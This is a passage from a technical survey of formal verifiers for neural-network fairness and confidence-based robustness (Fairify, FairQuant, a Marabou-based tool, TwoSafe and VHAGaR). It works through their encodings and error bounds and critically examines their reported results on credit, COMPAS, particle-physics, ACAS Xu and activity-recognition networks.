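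| FairQuant | any number of classes | whether one output is above zero | two outcomes |
| Zhang and Sun | any number of classes | how one output depends on the protected attribute | two outcomes |

Suppose a bank's network can approve an application, refer it to a human, or refuse it, with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃. Fairify's test for different signs would no longer work. Z3 would instead have to look for any of these three disagreements:

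- **approve and refer:** s₁ is the highest score for x, and s₂′ is the highest for x′
- **approve and refuse:** s₁ is the highest for x, and s₃′ is the highest for x′
- **refer and refuse:** s₂ is the highest for x, and s₃′ is the highest for x′

Swapping x and x′ covers the reverse cases. Each case adds four linear inequalities, two for each person. The splitting and pruning could stay the same because they depend only on the inputs and the hidden neurons. CertiFair's verifier could use the same three cases, but its training penalty would have to cover the changes in all three scores.

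FairQuant needs more work to handle three outcomes. Kim and colleagues sketch an extension that bounds each of the three scores and checks which outcome each group gets, but bounding the scores separately can be too loose. For example, if s₁ is always one point above s₂, approval always beats referral, but if s₁ ranges from 1 to 3 and s₂ from 0 to 2, the separate ranges overlap and don't show this. Bounding the differences s₁ − s₂, s₁ − s₃ and s₂ − s₃ would avoid the problem. FairQuant would also need a new rule for choosing which attribute to split, because the current rule measures the effect on a single output.

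Zhang and Sun's method would have to keep all three scores independent of the protected attribute. That would be sufficient for fairness, but a single replacement probability would have to satisfy the conditions for every score.

When the outcomes have a natural order, a simpler option is to train a network with one score and two cut-offs. A bank could refuse applications below the first cut-off, approve those above the second and refer the rest. Two people get different decisions only if at least one cut-off lies between their scores, so a two-outcome check at each cut-off would cover all three outcomes. This doesn't work for a network that has already been trained with three separate scores.

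### Can these tools check robustness?

Athavale and colleagues argued in 2024 that CertiFair and Fairify are unsuitable for verifying robustness because both tools divide the domain by categorical attributes and only compare inputs in the same part. They therefore miss any violation between inputs in different parts. Within a part, they count any change of class between neighbouring inputs as a violation, even at an ordinary decision boundary.

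The point about decision boundaries holds for both tools, because neither exempts inputs near a boundary from the relaxed property. Fairify found a counterexample for every relaxed query it settled. FairQuant has no relaxed version, so it can't check robustness to continuous changes.

The point about missing pairs is weaker. For exact fairness, the two people share all their unprotected attributes, so they always fall in the same part unless the tool also splits the protected attribute. FairQuant doesn't split it. CertiFair must also leave it unsplit, because otherwise its parts would contain no pairs to compare and every network would score 100% on the exact property.

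Fairify's method differs from the one Athavale and colleagues describe. It splits numerical attributes as well as categorical ones, but leaves an attribute whole if the query allows it to differ slightly between the two people being compared. The published algorithm does not exempt protected attributes from splitting, so if age were the protected attribute and each part covered ten years, Fairify would never compare a 30-year-old with a 60-year-old. The main experiments avoid this problem because their protected attributes have only a few values.

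John and colleagues had already used a method that doesn't lose these pairs. It fixes the two people's categorical values separately and goes through every permitted combination. This takes more runs, but it also compares people whose categorical values differ.

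## Confidence-based robustness by duplicating the network

The relaxed fairness property fails at ordinary decision boundaries because it exempts no one near them. The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues exempts inputs on which the network has low confidence. They call a network f globally 2-safe for a confidence threshold κ and a tolerance ε if

for all x, x′:  cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ  ⇒  class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

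Here conf(f(x)) is the softmax probability of the predicted class, and cond is a condition that selects the pairs of inputs to compare. For robustness, it selects pairs that are close together.

The tiny network with output y illustrates the threshold if y − 1 is taken as the score for "high" minus the score for "low". Changing each input by up to 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2, so it can't change the class of an input whose confidence is above sigmoid(0.2), or about 0.55. The network therefore meets the definition for ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.55. It fails at κ = 0.54 because the input (0.59, 0.2) gives y = 1.18 and a confidence of 0.545, but lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces y to 0.98, which changes the class to "low".

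The same network also meets the definition at κ = 0.75 for any ε, but only vacuously. Its output stays between 0 and 2, so its confidence never rises above sigmoid(1), or 0.731, and no input meets the confidence condition.

Only x has to be confident, which is why Athavale and colleagues later named this version "asymmetric". Suppose a network is 95% confident that a photograph shows a dog, and a small change to the photograph changes its output to "cat" with 60% confidence. This violates the property, even if the user discards any answer below 80% confidence. To satisfy the property, a network's confidence must be at or below κ at every point within ε of an input that gets a different class.

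### One condition for robustness and fairness

For robustness, cond requires each input to differ between x and x′ by at most its own tolerance. The distance between two categorical values is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, so any tolerance below 1 keeps a categorical attribute fixed.

For fairness, cond requires the sensitive attributes to differ and the other attributes to stay within their tolerances. The other categorical attributes have a tolerance of 0.5, so they must match. With two classes, κ = 0.5 and zero tolerance for the numerical attributes, this is the ordinary definition of individual fairness, except that it ignores exact ties.

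A higher threshold makes the fairness property weaker. A network can then satisfy it while treating a man and a woman with the same record differently, as long as its confidence in both decisions is below the threshold. Such applicants are near the cut-off, where a small bias is most likely to change the outcome.

The formula, read literally, also requires every sensitive attribute to differ at once. If a user lists both sex and race, the formula compares a white man with a Black woman but not with a white woman. The experiments avoid this problem by testing one sensitive attribute at a time.

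### Two copies of the network in Marabou

The tool uses Marabou, a sound and complete solver for ReLU networks. Marabou treats the input and output of each neuron as variables and searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, which can be linear equations and inequalities, ReLUs, maxima, absolute values, or alternatives joined by "or". Its core is a variant of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. When the current values violate a constraint, Marabou adjusts them. It also computes tighter bounds on the variables, which can show that a ReLU stays on one of its two linear pieces.

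To prove the property, the tool asks Marabou to find a violation:

1. It writes the network as constraints, then duplicates every variable and constraint so that the second copy runs on x′.
2. It adds cond, which links the inputs of the two copies.
3. For a class i, it requires that class i wins in the first copy with a confidence above κ, and that class i does not win in the second copy.
4. It repeats the search for every class.

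If Marabou shows that none of these searches has a solution, the property holds. If it finds a solution, the values of x and x′ are a possible counterexample.

Marabou has no "not equal" constraint, so Athavale and colleagues express "class i does not win" as two checks. The first tests whether the highest score in the second copy can be below class i's score, and the second tests whether it can be above. The highest score can't be below class i's score, so only the second check can find a violation.

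None of these four steps requires the network to have only two classes. The difficulty is the confidence condition, because it uses softmax, which is not piecewise linear and which Marabou can't represent.

### Replacing softmax with straight lines

The tool replaces softmax with its lower bound, sigmoid(margin − ln(n − 1)), which needs only a maximum and a sigmoid.

The sigmoid is still a curve, so the tool approximates it with 35 line segments, accurate to within δ = 0.005. It chooses the segments with the Remez algorithm, a standard method for keeping an approximation's largest error small. It then subtracts another δ so that the approximated confidence never exceeds the true one.

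Marabou has no "if" construct for choosing the right segment, so the tool uses minima and maxima instead. To the left of zero the sigmoid curves upwards, and the highest of the extended lines is the right one. To the right of zero it curves downwards, and the lowest line is the right one. With two lines on each side, the approximation is:

left = min(0.5, max(0, q₁, q₂))

right = max(0.5, min(1, q₃, q₄))

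sigmoid ≈ left + right − 0.5

The formula in the paper swaps the 0.5 and the 1 in the right half. Read literally, that half would equal 1 everywhere.

The line segments are unnecessary. The lower bound exceeds κ exactly when the margin exceeds ln(κ/(1 − κ)) + ln(n − 1), and requiring this margin takes just n − 1 linear inequalities once class i is the winner. Using these inequalities would also remove the error δ, but not the error from replacing log-sum-exp.

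### How the error grows with the number of classes

The size of the remaining error follows from the two bounds on softmax. If r is exp(margin), the true confidence is at most r/(r + 1), while the lower bound is r/(r + n − 1). The gap between them is widest when r = √(n − 1), where it equals (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)². Athavale and colleagues add 2δ for the line segments, so the approximated confidence falls short of the true one by at most

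b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

The soundness theorem uses b as a safety margin. To prove the property for every input with a true confidence above κ, the user runs the search with a threshold of κ − b. The theorem also requires the approximated confidence to be above 0.5, which ensures that the class with that confidence is the network's actual answer.

The proof also applies this reasoning to x′, even though x′ can have any confidence. This gap in the proof is easy to fix for networks with few classes. The approximation applies the same increasing function to the difference between each class's score and the highest score among the other classes, so the class with the highest score still has the highest value after the approximation.

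In the table below, the two middle columns leave out δ. The last two columns include it and give the lowest κ for which the approximated confidence is certain to be above 0.5.

| Classes | Largest error | Largest error at a true confidence of 0.99 | Lowest κ, using b | Lowest κ, using the error at κ itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
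| 10 | 0.50 | 0.07 | none | 0.90 |

With ten classes, b is 0.51. To certify a network at a confidence of 0.99, the user would have to run the search at 0.48, which is below the theorem's limit of 0.5. The search would also be far too strict, because a disagreement at a true confidence of 0.6 could make it fail, although the user only asked about inputs above 0.99.

The theorem says so little for ten classes because b is a worst case over all confidence levels. For ten classes, the worst case occurs at a true confidence of 0.75, which the approximation can reduce to 0.25. At a true confidence of p, the same two bounds show that the approximated confidence is at least

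p/(p + (n − 1)(1 − p))

apart from δ. For p = 0.99 and ten classes, this is 0.917, so the loss is only about 0.07. A search at 0.90 would therefore be enough to certify the network at 0.99, even after allowing for δ. The existing encoding could thus prove useful properties of ten-class networks if the theorem used the error at κ instead of the worst case. The lowest κ would still rise with the number of classes, to about 0.99 for a hundred.

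In 2026, Athavale and colleagues wrote that this error grows linearly with the number of classes and reaches up to 0.40 for five. But the 2024 formula gives 0.33 for five classes, or 0.34 with δ included, and it grows more slowly than linearly because its first term stays below 1.

### Results on four small networks

Athavale and colleagues tested the tool on German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and Law School, a dataset of about 27,000 law students used to predict who will pass the bar exam. They trained one network per dataset, each with up to 50 neurons. The 2026 paper gives the largest size as 15 ReLUs. The two figures may differ because a count of neurons can include inputs and outputs.

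Three of the networks have two classes, but the COMPAS network has three. The paper doesn't name these classes, but they are probably low, medium and high risk, the categories COMPAS itself uses.

Marabou checked the German Credit network for robustness with tolerances from 0.001 to 1 and confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. It found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75. Raising the threshold only exempts more inputs, so a binary search can find the lowest threshold at which the network is robust. For German Credit, the search found 0.75 in 45 seconds. Marabou proved the other three networks robust for confidences above 0.5, with each proof taking at most 50 seconds.

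These robustness proofs may guarantee very little. According to Athavale and colleagues, the German Credit network is robust at a confidence of 0.75 for all input distances. If the distance is large enough, every pair of inputs counts as close, so if even one input had a confidence above 0.75, the network would have to assign every input to the same class. But the counterexamples below 0.7 show that the network outputs both classes. Taken literally, the claim therefore means that no input has a confidence above 0.75, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

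The Adult and Law School results raise a different doubt. With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost no inputs. If the proofs hold at that threshold, the networks must either give a single answer across each connected part of the domain or have nearly equal scores all around their decision boundaries. A network that gives almost everyone the same answer would be consistent with the proofs. That might also explain the 77% accuracy on Adult, where the fairness researchers' networks reached 83% to 85% with ordinary training.

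Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can be vacuously safe. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, and that improving calibration is a separate problem. But a verifier's user still needs to know whether a particular proof covers any inputs. A simple check would be to use Marabou to search for any input with confidence above the threshold, which takes only one copy of the network.

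The fairness results were more mixed:

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proof | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proof | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
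| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proof | 171 minutes |

The German Credit proofs are close to full individual fairness, which Fairify and FairQuant did not prove for any network in their main experiments. But after allowing for 2δ, a search at 0.5 covers only true confidences above 0.51, or score differences above 0.04, so gender could still decide the outcome for applicants closer to the boundary.

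The COMPAS network passed the robustness test but failed the fairness test. These results are consistent because a robustness test with a tolerance below 1 keeps ethnicity fixed, while the fairness test compares people whose ethnicity differs.

Athavale and colleagues describe the COMPAS guarantee at 0.999 as the result of a search at 0.828, because the error for three classes is 0.171. When they ran the network on a counterexample from Marabou, its true confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and that the range in between is undecided.

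These figures are inconsistent. With three classes, an input with a true confidence of 0.969 has an approximated confidence of at least 0.93. A search at 0.828 would therefore have included this counterexample and could not have ended in a proof. If the search ran at 0.999, the theorem would only cover true confidences above 1.17, but confidence cannot exceed 1. The counterexample is reliable because it was checked on the real network, but the proof is unreliable, at least until someone repeats the search and reports which threshold Marabou used.

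### A limit in practice

In principle, the tool's definition and encoding work for any number of classes, and Athavale and colleagues present it as an advance on verifiers that handle only binary classifiers. They put its practical limit at two to five classes because the softmax error grows with their number. Their original experiments stop at three, and the only three-class fairness proof they report is the doubtful one at 0.999. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues ran the tool on five- and six-class networks, where it reported spurious counterexamples or ran out of time or memory.

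A tighter treatment of softmax would reduce the spurious counterexamples but not the size of the search. Those five- and six-class networks have between 80 and 500 ReLUs, and self-composition doubles that number. The encoding also links the two copies only at their inputs and in the final comparison of classes. Marabou has no direct constraint that a neuron must have nearly the same value in both copies, so it has to derive this from the inputs, layer by layer.

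## TwoSafe: tracking the difference between two runs

Marabou has to derive layer by layer that two neighbouring inputs produce similar values inside a network. TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues presented in 2026, directly bounds the difference between the two runs at every neuron, as well as the values in each run. It builds on VeryDiff, which does the same for two different networks running on one input.

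### Zonotopes

Both tools describe sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of generators, which are directions of movement. Each generator has its own variable between −1 and 1 that sets how far to move along it. In the tiny network, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the input zonotope is

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁  and  x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂

The range of such an expression is the constant plus or minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Weighted sums of these expressions are exact. Here x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which ranges from 0 to 2, and x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which ranges from −1 to 1. Unlike separate ranges, these expressions also record that both results depend on the same two inputs.

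The first ReLU changes nothing because its sum is never negative. The second may be on or off, and a zonotope can't follow the bend in between. The standard rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. For a sum t between −1 and 1, max(0, t) always lies between 0.5t and 0.5t + 0.5. The rule therefore writes

z₂ = 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃

where the new variable e₃ stands for the unknown position between the lines. Adding the two ReLUs gives y = 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which ranges from 0 to 2.5. The true maximum is 2, and bounding each ReLU separately gave 3.

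Athavale and colleagues do this calculation with an error term twice as large as the standard rule needs. Their bound of 3 is sound, but it makes the zonotope look no better than separate ranges.

### A third zonotope for the difference

Suppose two copies of the tiny network run on the same input. Their outputs are equal, but each copy's zonotope has its own error variable, e₃ or e₃′. Subtracting one output from the other therefore leaves 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₃′, so the computed bounds on the difference are −0.5 and 0.5 instead of zero.

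VeryDiff avoids this by carrying a third zonotope for the difference itself. If both runs use the same weights, a layer of weighted sums multiplies the difference by those weights, and the added constants cancel. At a ReLU, the rule depends on what the other two zonotopes show about each run:

| One run | Other run | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | zero |
| on | on | unchanged |
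| on | off | the value in the run that is on |
| undecided | off | the approximated value in the undecided run |
| undecided | on | the old difference plus a correction, with a new error variable |
| undecided | undecided | an approximation based on the old difference, with a new error variable |

The last rule works because a ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. If the two sums differ by d, the outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. When d lies between −0.2 and 0.2, for example, the new difference lies between 0.5d − 0.1 and 0.5d + 0.1. The error depends on how far apart the two runs are, which can be much less than the neuron's range. If the inputs are equal, d is zero and there is no error.

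### Encoding pairs of neighbouring inputs

In TwoSafe, the two inputs differ, so the difference no longer starts at zero. The three starting zonotopes must describe all pairs x and x′ that lie in the domain and within ε of each other. For a single input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, these are all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1.

Writing both x and x′ as 0.5 + 0.5e and their difference as 0.1d, with its own variable d, is simple but unsound. The expressions for x and x′ are identical, so only pairs with x = x′ fit all three expressions. The verifier would never check the pair 0 and 0.1, so it could "prove" a false claim.

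Adding the shift to one input, x′ = 0.5 + 0.5e + 0.1d, covers every pair, but x′ can then range from −0.1 to 1.1. The verifier may therefore report violations at inputs outside the domain.

Athavale and colleagues solve this by giving the two inputs one shared generator and a small private one each:

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q′

x − x′ = 0.05q − 0.05q′

The shared variable p moves both inputs together between 0.05 and 0.95, and the private variables q and q′ each move one input by up to 0.05. For instance, the pair 0 and 0.1 has p = −1, q = −1 and q′ = 1. The TwoSafe paper calls this a differential halo zonotope, because the private variables surround each shared point with a small halo. It also proves, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the encoding contains exactly the permitted pairs. A network with several inputs needs three variables for each input.

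For the tiny network with ε = 0.1, the true output can change by at most 0.2. Different calculations give these bounds on the change:

- **two unrelated ranges:** 2.5
- **subtracting the two output zonotopes:** 0.7
- **the difference zonotope:** 0.3

The two separate error variables account for 0.5 of the 0.7. The difference zonotope replaces them with a single error of 0.1.

When a bound is too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of a generator's variable. Splitting p at zero gives two overlapping pieces, one with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the other with inputs from 0.45 to 1. Every permitted pair has some value of p, so it lies entirely within at least one piece. Splitting the input domain at 0.5 would instead lose pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, because the two inputs fall in different pieces. Athavale and colleagues had raised this problem about the fairness tools.

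### Requiring confidence on both inputs

The definition that Athavale and colleagues introduced in 2024 is asymmetric, because only x has to be confident. TwoSafe can check that version and also a new, symmetric one:

for all x, x′:  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ and conf(f(x′)) > τ  ⇒  class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

At a threshold of 0.8, the earlier photograph that changes from "dog" to "cat" no longer counts as a violation. Athavale and colleagues have in mind a user who rejects answers below the threshold or passes them to a person. For that user, the property rules out two accepted answers that contradict each other. It still allows a small change to turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. The property is much less useful to someone who acts on every answer.

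Their example of the difference between the two definitions is a network with one input x and two scores, x and 0. It chooses the first class when x is zero or more, and the probability of that class is sigmoid(x). A confidence of at least 0.75 requires x to be at least ln 3, about 1.10, or at most −1.10. Confident inputs from different classes are at least 2.20 apart, so the network satisfies the symmetric property for ε = 1.5. It fails the asymmetric property because the input 1.1 is confidently in the first class, while −0.4, which is 1.5 away, is in the second class with a confidence of 0.60. For the same ε, the symmetric property holds from a threshold of about 0.68, and the asymmetric one only from about 0.82.

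Athavale and colleagues prove that asymmetric robustness implies symmetric robustness at the same ε and any equal or higher threshold. When the domain is a box, it also implies symmetric robustness at 2ε. If two confident inputs are within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε of both. By asymmetric robustness, the midpoint has the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class.

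### One linear program for each pair of classes

After propagating the three zonotopes, TwoSafe has expressions for the scores s of the first run, the scores s′ of the second, and their difference. For each ordered pair of classes j and k, it asks whether the generators' variables can take values that meet these conditions:

1. sⱼ ≥ sₗ + t₁ for every other class l, so class j wins the first run by a margin of at least t₁.
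2. s′ₖ ≥ s′ₗ + t₂ for every other class l, so class k wins the second run by at least t₂.
3. s − s′ equals the value given by the difference zonotope.

Every condition is linear, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The symmetric property uses t₁ = t₂ = ln(τ/(1−τ)), and the asymmetric one sets t₂ to zero. If no pair of classes has a solution, the property holds for that piece of the domain. If any pair has a solution, TwoSafe runs the real network on the corresponding inputs. If the network violates the property on those inputs, the search ends. Otherwise, TwoSafe splits the piece in two and tries again.

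A five-class network needs up to 20 of these programs per piece, each with eight inequalities and five equations besides the limits on the variables. To save time, TwoSafe first solves a smaller program without the conditions on the second run's winner, and builds the full one only if the smaller one is inconclusive. It also stores the cases it has already ruled out.

The difference zonotope helps with the third condition. In the tiny network, a threshold of 0.6 requires "high" to lead by at least 0.41 in the first run. The lead can change by at most 0.3, so "high" still leads by at least about 0.11 in the second run, and the program has no solution. With the bound of 0.7 from plain subtraction, a solution would exist and TwoSafe would have to split.

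Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference helps only when the property requires a margin. It slowed VeryDiff down when they tried to prove that two networks always choose the same class, with no confidence threshold. A class that barely wins in one network can lose in the other even if their outputs differ only slightly, so a bound on the difference rules out very little. With confidence thresholds, tracking the difference made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster on networks for particle physics.

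The margin condition replaces the older tool's 35 line segments. With more than two classes, it also admits some inputs whose confidence is below τ. For the thresholds in the TwoSafe experiments, the table shows how low that confidence can be and how far class j's lead over class k must fall to produce a violation. In the asymmetric case, the lead must fall from at least t = ln(τ/(1−τ)) to zero or less. In the symmetric case, it must fall to −t or less, which doubles the minimum fall.

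| Threshold τ | Fall in the lead, asymmetric | Fall in the lead, symmetric | Lowest confidence admitted, 5 classes | Lowest confidence admitted, 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 9.19 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

This loss of precision is small at high thresholds, unlike the older tool's fixed error allowance, but it matters at low ones. With five classes and τ = 0.6, TwoSafe has to rule out disagreements on some inputs whose confidence is only 0.27. If the network does disagree on such a pair, TwoSafe can't prove the property, even if the property is true. Splitting doesn't help, because the pair meets the margin condition in the real network. TwoSafe also correctly rejects the pair as a counterexample, so it keeps splitting until it runs out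 of time or memory.

### Results on four networks

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe and the older tool on four networks, with a two-hour time limit and 32 GB of memory. Law comes from the 2024 experiments. LHC sorts jets of particles from CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five types. HAR (human activity recognition) uses data from wearable sensors to tell whether a person is walking, standing or doing something else.

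| Network | Inputs | Normalised region | ReLUs | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | −1 to 1 for every input | 7 | 2 |
| LHC | 16 | −0.5 to 0.5 for every input | 80 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | a small box | 300 | 5 |
| HAR | 561 | −1 to 1 for every input | 500 | 6 |

The next table gives the outcomes. Where the older tool's results for the two properties differ, the asymmetric one comes first.

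| Network | ε | τ | TwoSafe, asymmetric | TwoSafe, symmetric | Older tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.6 | proof, 1.3 to 1.5 s | proof, 2.0 s | proof, 2.0 to 2.3 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | timeout | timeout | spurious counterexample |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proof, 58 s | spurious counterexample |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proof, 0.7 s | proof, 38 s | spurious counterexample |
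| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | proof, 2.4 s | proof, 5.4 s | timeout |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proof, 115 min | timeout; spurious counterexample |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proof, 112 min | proof, 106 min | timeout; spurious counterexample |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proof, 182 s | proof, 146 s | timeout |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | proof, 1.4 to 2.4 s | proof, 6 to 12 s | out of memory |
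| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timeout | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proof, 11 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proof, 2.5 s | proof, 7 s | out of memory |

Out of 20 combinations of network, ε and τ, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for 12 and the symmetric property for 15, and it refuted the symmetric property once. The older tool produced valid results only for Law, where there are two classes and the tool's treatment of softmax has almost no error. On the other networks it returned spurious counterexamples, each in about five seconds or less.

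How far the lead must fall for a violation explains most of TwoSafe's successes and failures. For LHC, TwoSafe found a proof whenever the required fall was 2.20 or more and timed out whenever it was 1.69 or less. For HAR with ε = 0.01, the smallest required fall with a proof was 4.39, and every attempt at 2.77 or below failed to produce one. For ACAS Xu, the smallest was 0.81, and the running time drops steadily as the required fall increases, from 115 minutes at 0.81 to 146 seconds at 9.19. This suggests that TwoSafe proves the symmetric property more often mainly because that property doubles the required fall.

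The single counterexample also shows that HAR fails the asymmetric property at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, where TwoSafe ran out of memory, because asymmetric robustness implies symmetric robustness. By the midpoint argument, HAR fails the asymmetric property even at ε = 0.005. TwoSafe proved this property at the same threshold for ε = 0.001, so the largest tolerance for which it holds lies between 0.001 and 0.005.

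The symmetric property is weaker but can take longer to prove. On LHC at a threshold of 0.9, TwoSafe took 38 seconds for the symmetric property and 0.7 seconds for the asymmetric one. A user who only wants the symmetric guarantee may therefore save time by trying the asymmetric one first.

These experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the difference zonotope. TwoSafe also handles softmax better and uses a different solver, and Athavale and colleagues don't test these changes separately. They also don't compare TwoSafe with a leading general verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, running on two joined copies of a network.

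The closest evidence comes from a test of VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues used to compare particle-jet networks with smaller, pruned versions. VeryDiff certified 77 cases, while α,β-CROWN certified 18. Both networks in each comparison received the same input, so the difference between the two runs started at zero, which makes it easier to track than in TwoSafe.

### How much the proofs cover

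"Global" means something different for each network in the table. The ACAS Xu proofs cover a box in which one input lies between 0.6 and 0.68, two others lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the last two lie in intervals of width 0.05. If every input is scaled to between −1 and 1, as Athavale and colleagues describe, the box contains about 1/160,000 of the input space.

The LHC region may also be small compared with the spread of real data. Teuber and colleagues measured the inputs to their LHC networks in standard deviations from the mean. If TwoSafe uses the same scaling, its region covers half a standard deviation on either side of the mean. A normally distributed input falls within that range only 38% of the time, so most real jets would probably fall outside it on at least one of their 16 inputs.

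Robustness in the region also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Teuber and colleagues trained an LHC network with the same two layers of 40 ReLUs, and it was about 75% accurate. Athavale and colleagues describe such networks as actively deployed, but Teuber and colleagues say only that these networks could eventually filter collision data at CERN.

HAR does cover its entire normalised input space, and its 561 inputs make this the most impressive result. But its designers trained it with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero, and smaller weights help keep small differences between the two runs from growing. TwoSafe proved every successful HAR case without splitting, while the smaller ACAS Xu network needed between 2,838 and 168,798 splits for the symmetric property. With three variables for each of 561 inputs, splitting is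 unlikely to help when a HAR proof fails at the first attempt. The result is therefore weak evidence of how TwoSafe would handle an ordinary network with 500 ReLUs.

The tolerances are small too. On LHC and ACAS Xu, Athavale and colleagues tried no ε above 0.001, which is 1/2,000 of the range on a scale from −1 to 1. On HAR, they also tried 0.01, or 1/200 of the range, but at that tolerance TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property only at a threshold of 0.99.

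The Isabelle proofs cover the encoding of pairs and the splitting in exact arithmetic but, as is usual, not the software itself. TwoSafe builds on an existing equivalence verifier, and Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled argument that the results of such verifiers hold despite rounding errors.

A more basic worry is that some of the guarantees may be vacuous, as the 2024 result for German Credit appears to be. Low scores alone can make a guarantee vacuous. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 leaves every answer unchanged, but it reduces a two-class confidence of 0.99 to about 0.51. The rescaled network then satisfies the property at a threshold of 0.6 unless the original network's two scores differed by more than 40 for some input, which is a much larger gap than a confidence of 0.99 requires.

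TwoSafe searches for confident inputs only by running the network at the centres of the zonotopes it has processed and checking the confidence there. Athavale and colleagues found confident inputs this way for Law, LHC and HAR, but not for ACAS Xu. They don't report the classes of those inputs. This matters for the symmetric property because if only one class ever reaches the confidence threshold, no two confident inputs can disagree and the property holds trivially.

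A search on a single copy of the network, like the one suggested above for the 2024 tool, should settle whether the ACAS Xu proofs are vacuous. For each of the five classes, it would check whether any input in the box gives that class a margin of at least ln(τ/(1−τ)). If no class can reach that margin, the proofs at threshold τ are vacuous.

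## VHAGaR: the smallest margin at which a class is safe

A TwoSafe user has to choose a confidence threshold in advance, and a proof at that threshold may be vacuous. VHAGaR, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen presented in 2024, calculates the threshold instead. For a given class and kind of change to the input, it looks for the smallest margin at which no such change can move an input out of that class. It works on image classifiers, and all the networks in its experiments have ten classes.

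### The property

A perturbation is a rule for changing an image, with limits on the size of the change. VHAGaR supports seven, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Perturbation | Change to the image | What the verifier must consider |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | each pixel moves by up to ε | a separate amount for every pixel |
| Brightness | every pixel moves by the same amount | one amount |
| Contrast | the same factor multiplies every pixel | one factor |
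| Occlusion | a square turns black | position and size of the square |
| Patch | each pixel in a square moves by up to ε | position, size and an amount for each pixel in the square |
| Translation | the image shifts | two distances |
| Rotation | the image turns | nothing, because the software handles one fixed angle at a time |

A network f is δ-globally robust for class c if, for every input x and every permitted change from x to x′,

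(score of c on x) − (highest other score on x) ≥ δ  ⇒  class(f(x′)) = c

Only x needs a high margin, as in the asymmetric property. The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest δ for which the claim holds.

In the tiny network, let the margin of "high" be y − 1. If the perturbation sets x₂ to zero, the output becomes 2x₁, so an input can switch from "high" to "low" only if x₁ is at most 0.5. The highest margin among such inputs is 0.5, at (0.5, 1), and every "high" input with a larger margin is safe. If the perturbation sets x₁ to zero instead, the output becomes x₂, which is never above 1. Every "high" input then switches. The bound is 1, the highest margin the network can reach, so the guarantee covers no inputs.

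The targeted version rules out only one new class t, so its conclusion is class(f(x′)) ≠ t. For instance, a user can ask when a handwritten 2 is safe from being classified as a 3. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted versions are the same, because there is only one other class. With ten, each class has nine targeted bounds, and the untargeted bound is the largest of them.

These bounds can differ widely. For one network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen blackened a 5×5 square near the centre of the image. This change cannot make the network classify a 5 as a 4 if the margin is above 2, but the corresponding bound for a 0 is 13. The untargeted bound for 5 is therefore at least 13 and does not show that the change rarely produces a 4.

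### From "every input" to a maximum

The solvers VHAGaR relies on can't handle a condition that must hold for every value in a continuous range. VHAGaR therefore searches for the highest margin at which the perturbation can still change the class. Every margin above that is safe, so the highest unsafe margin and the smallest safe one differ only by the smallest step the computer can represent.

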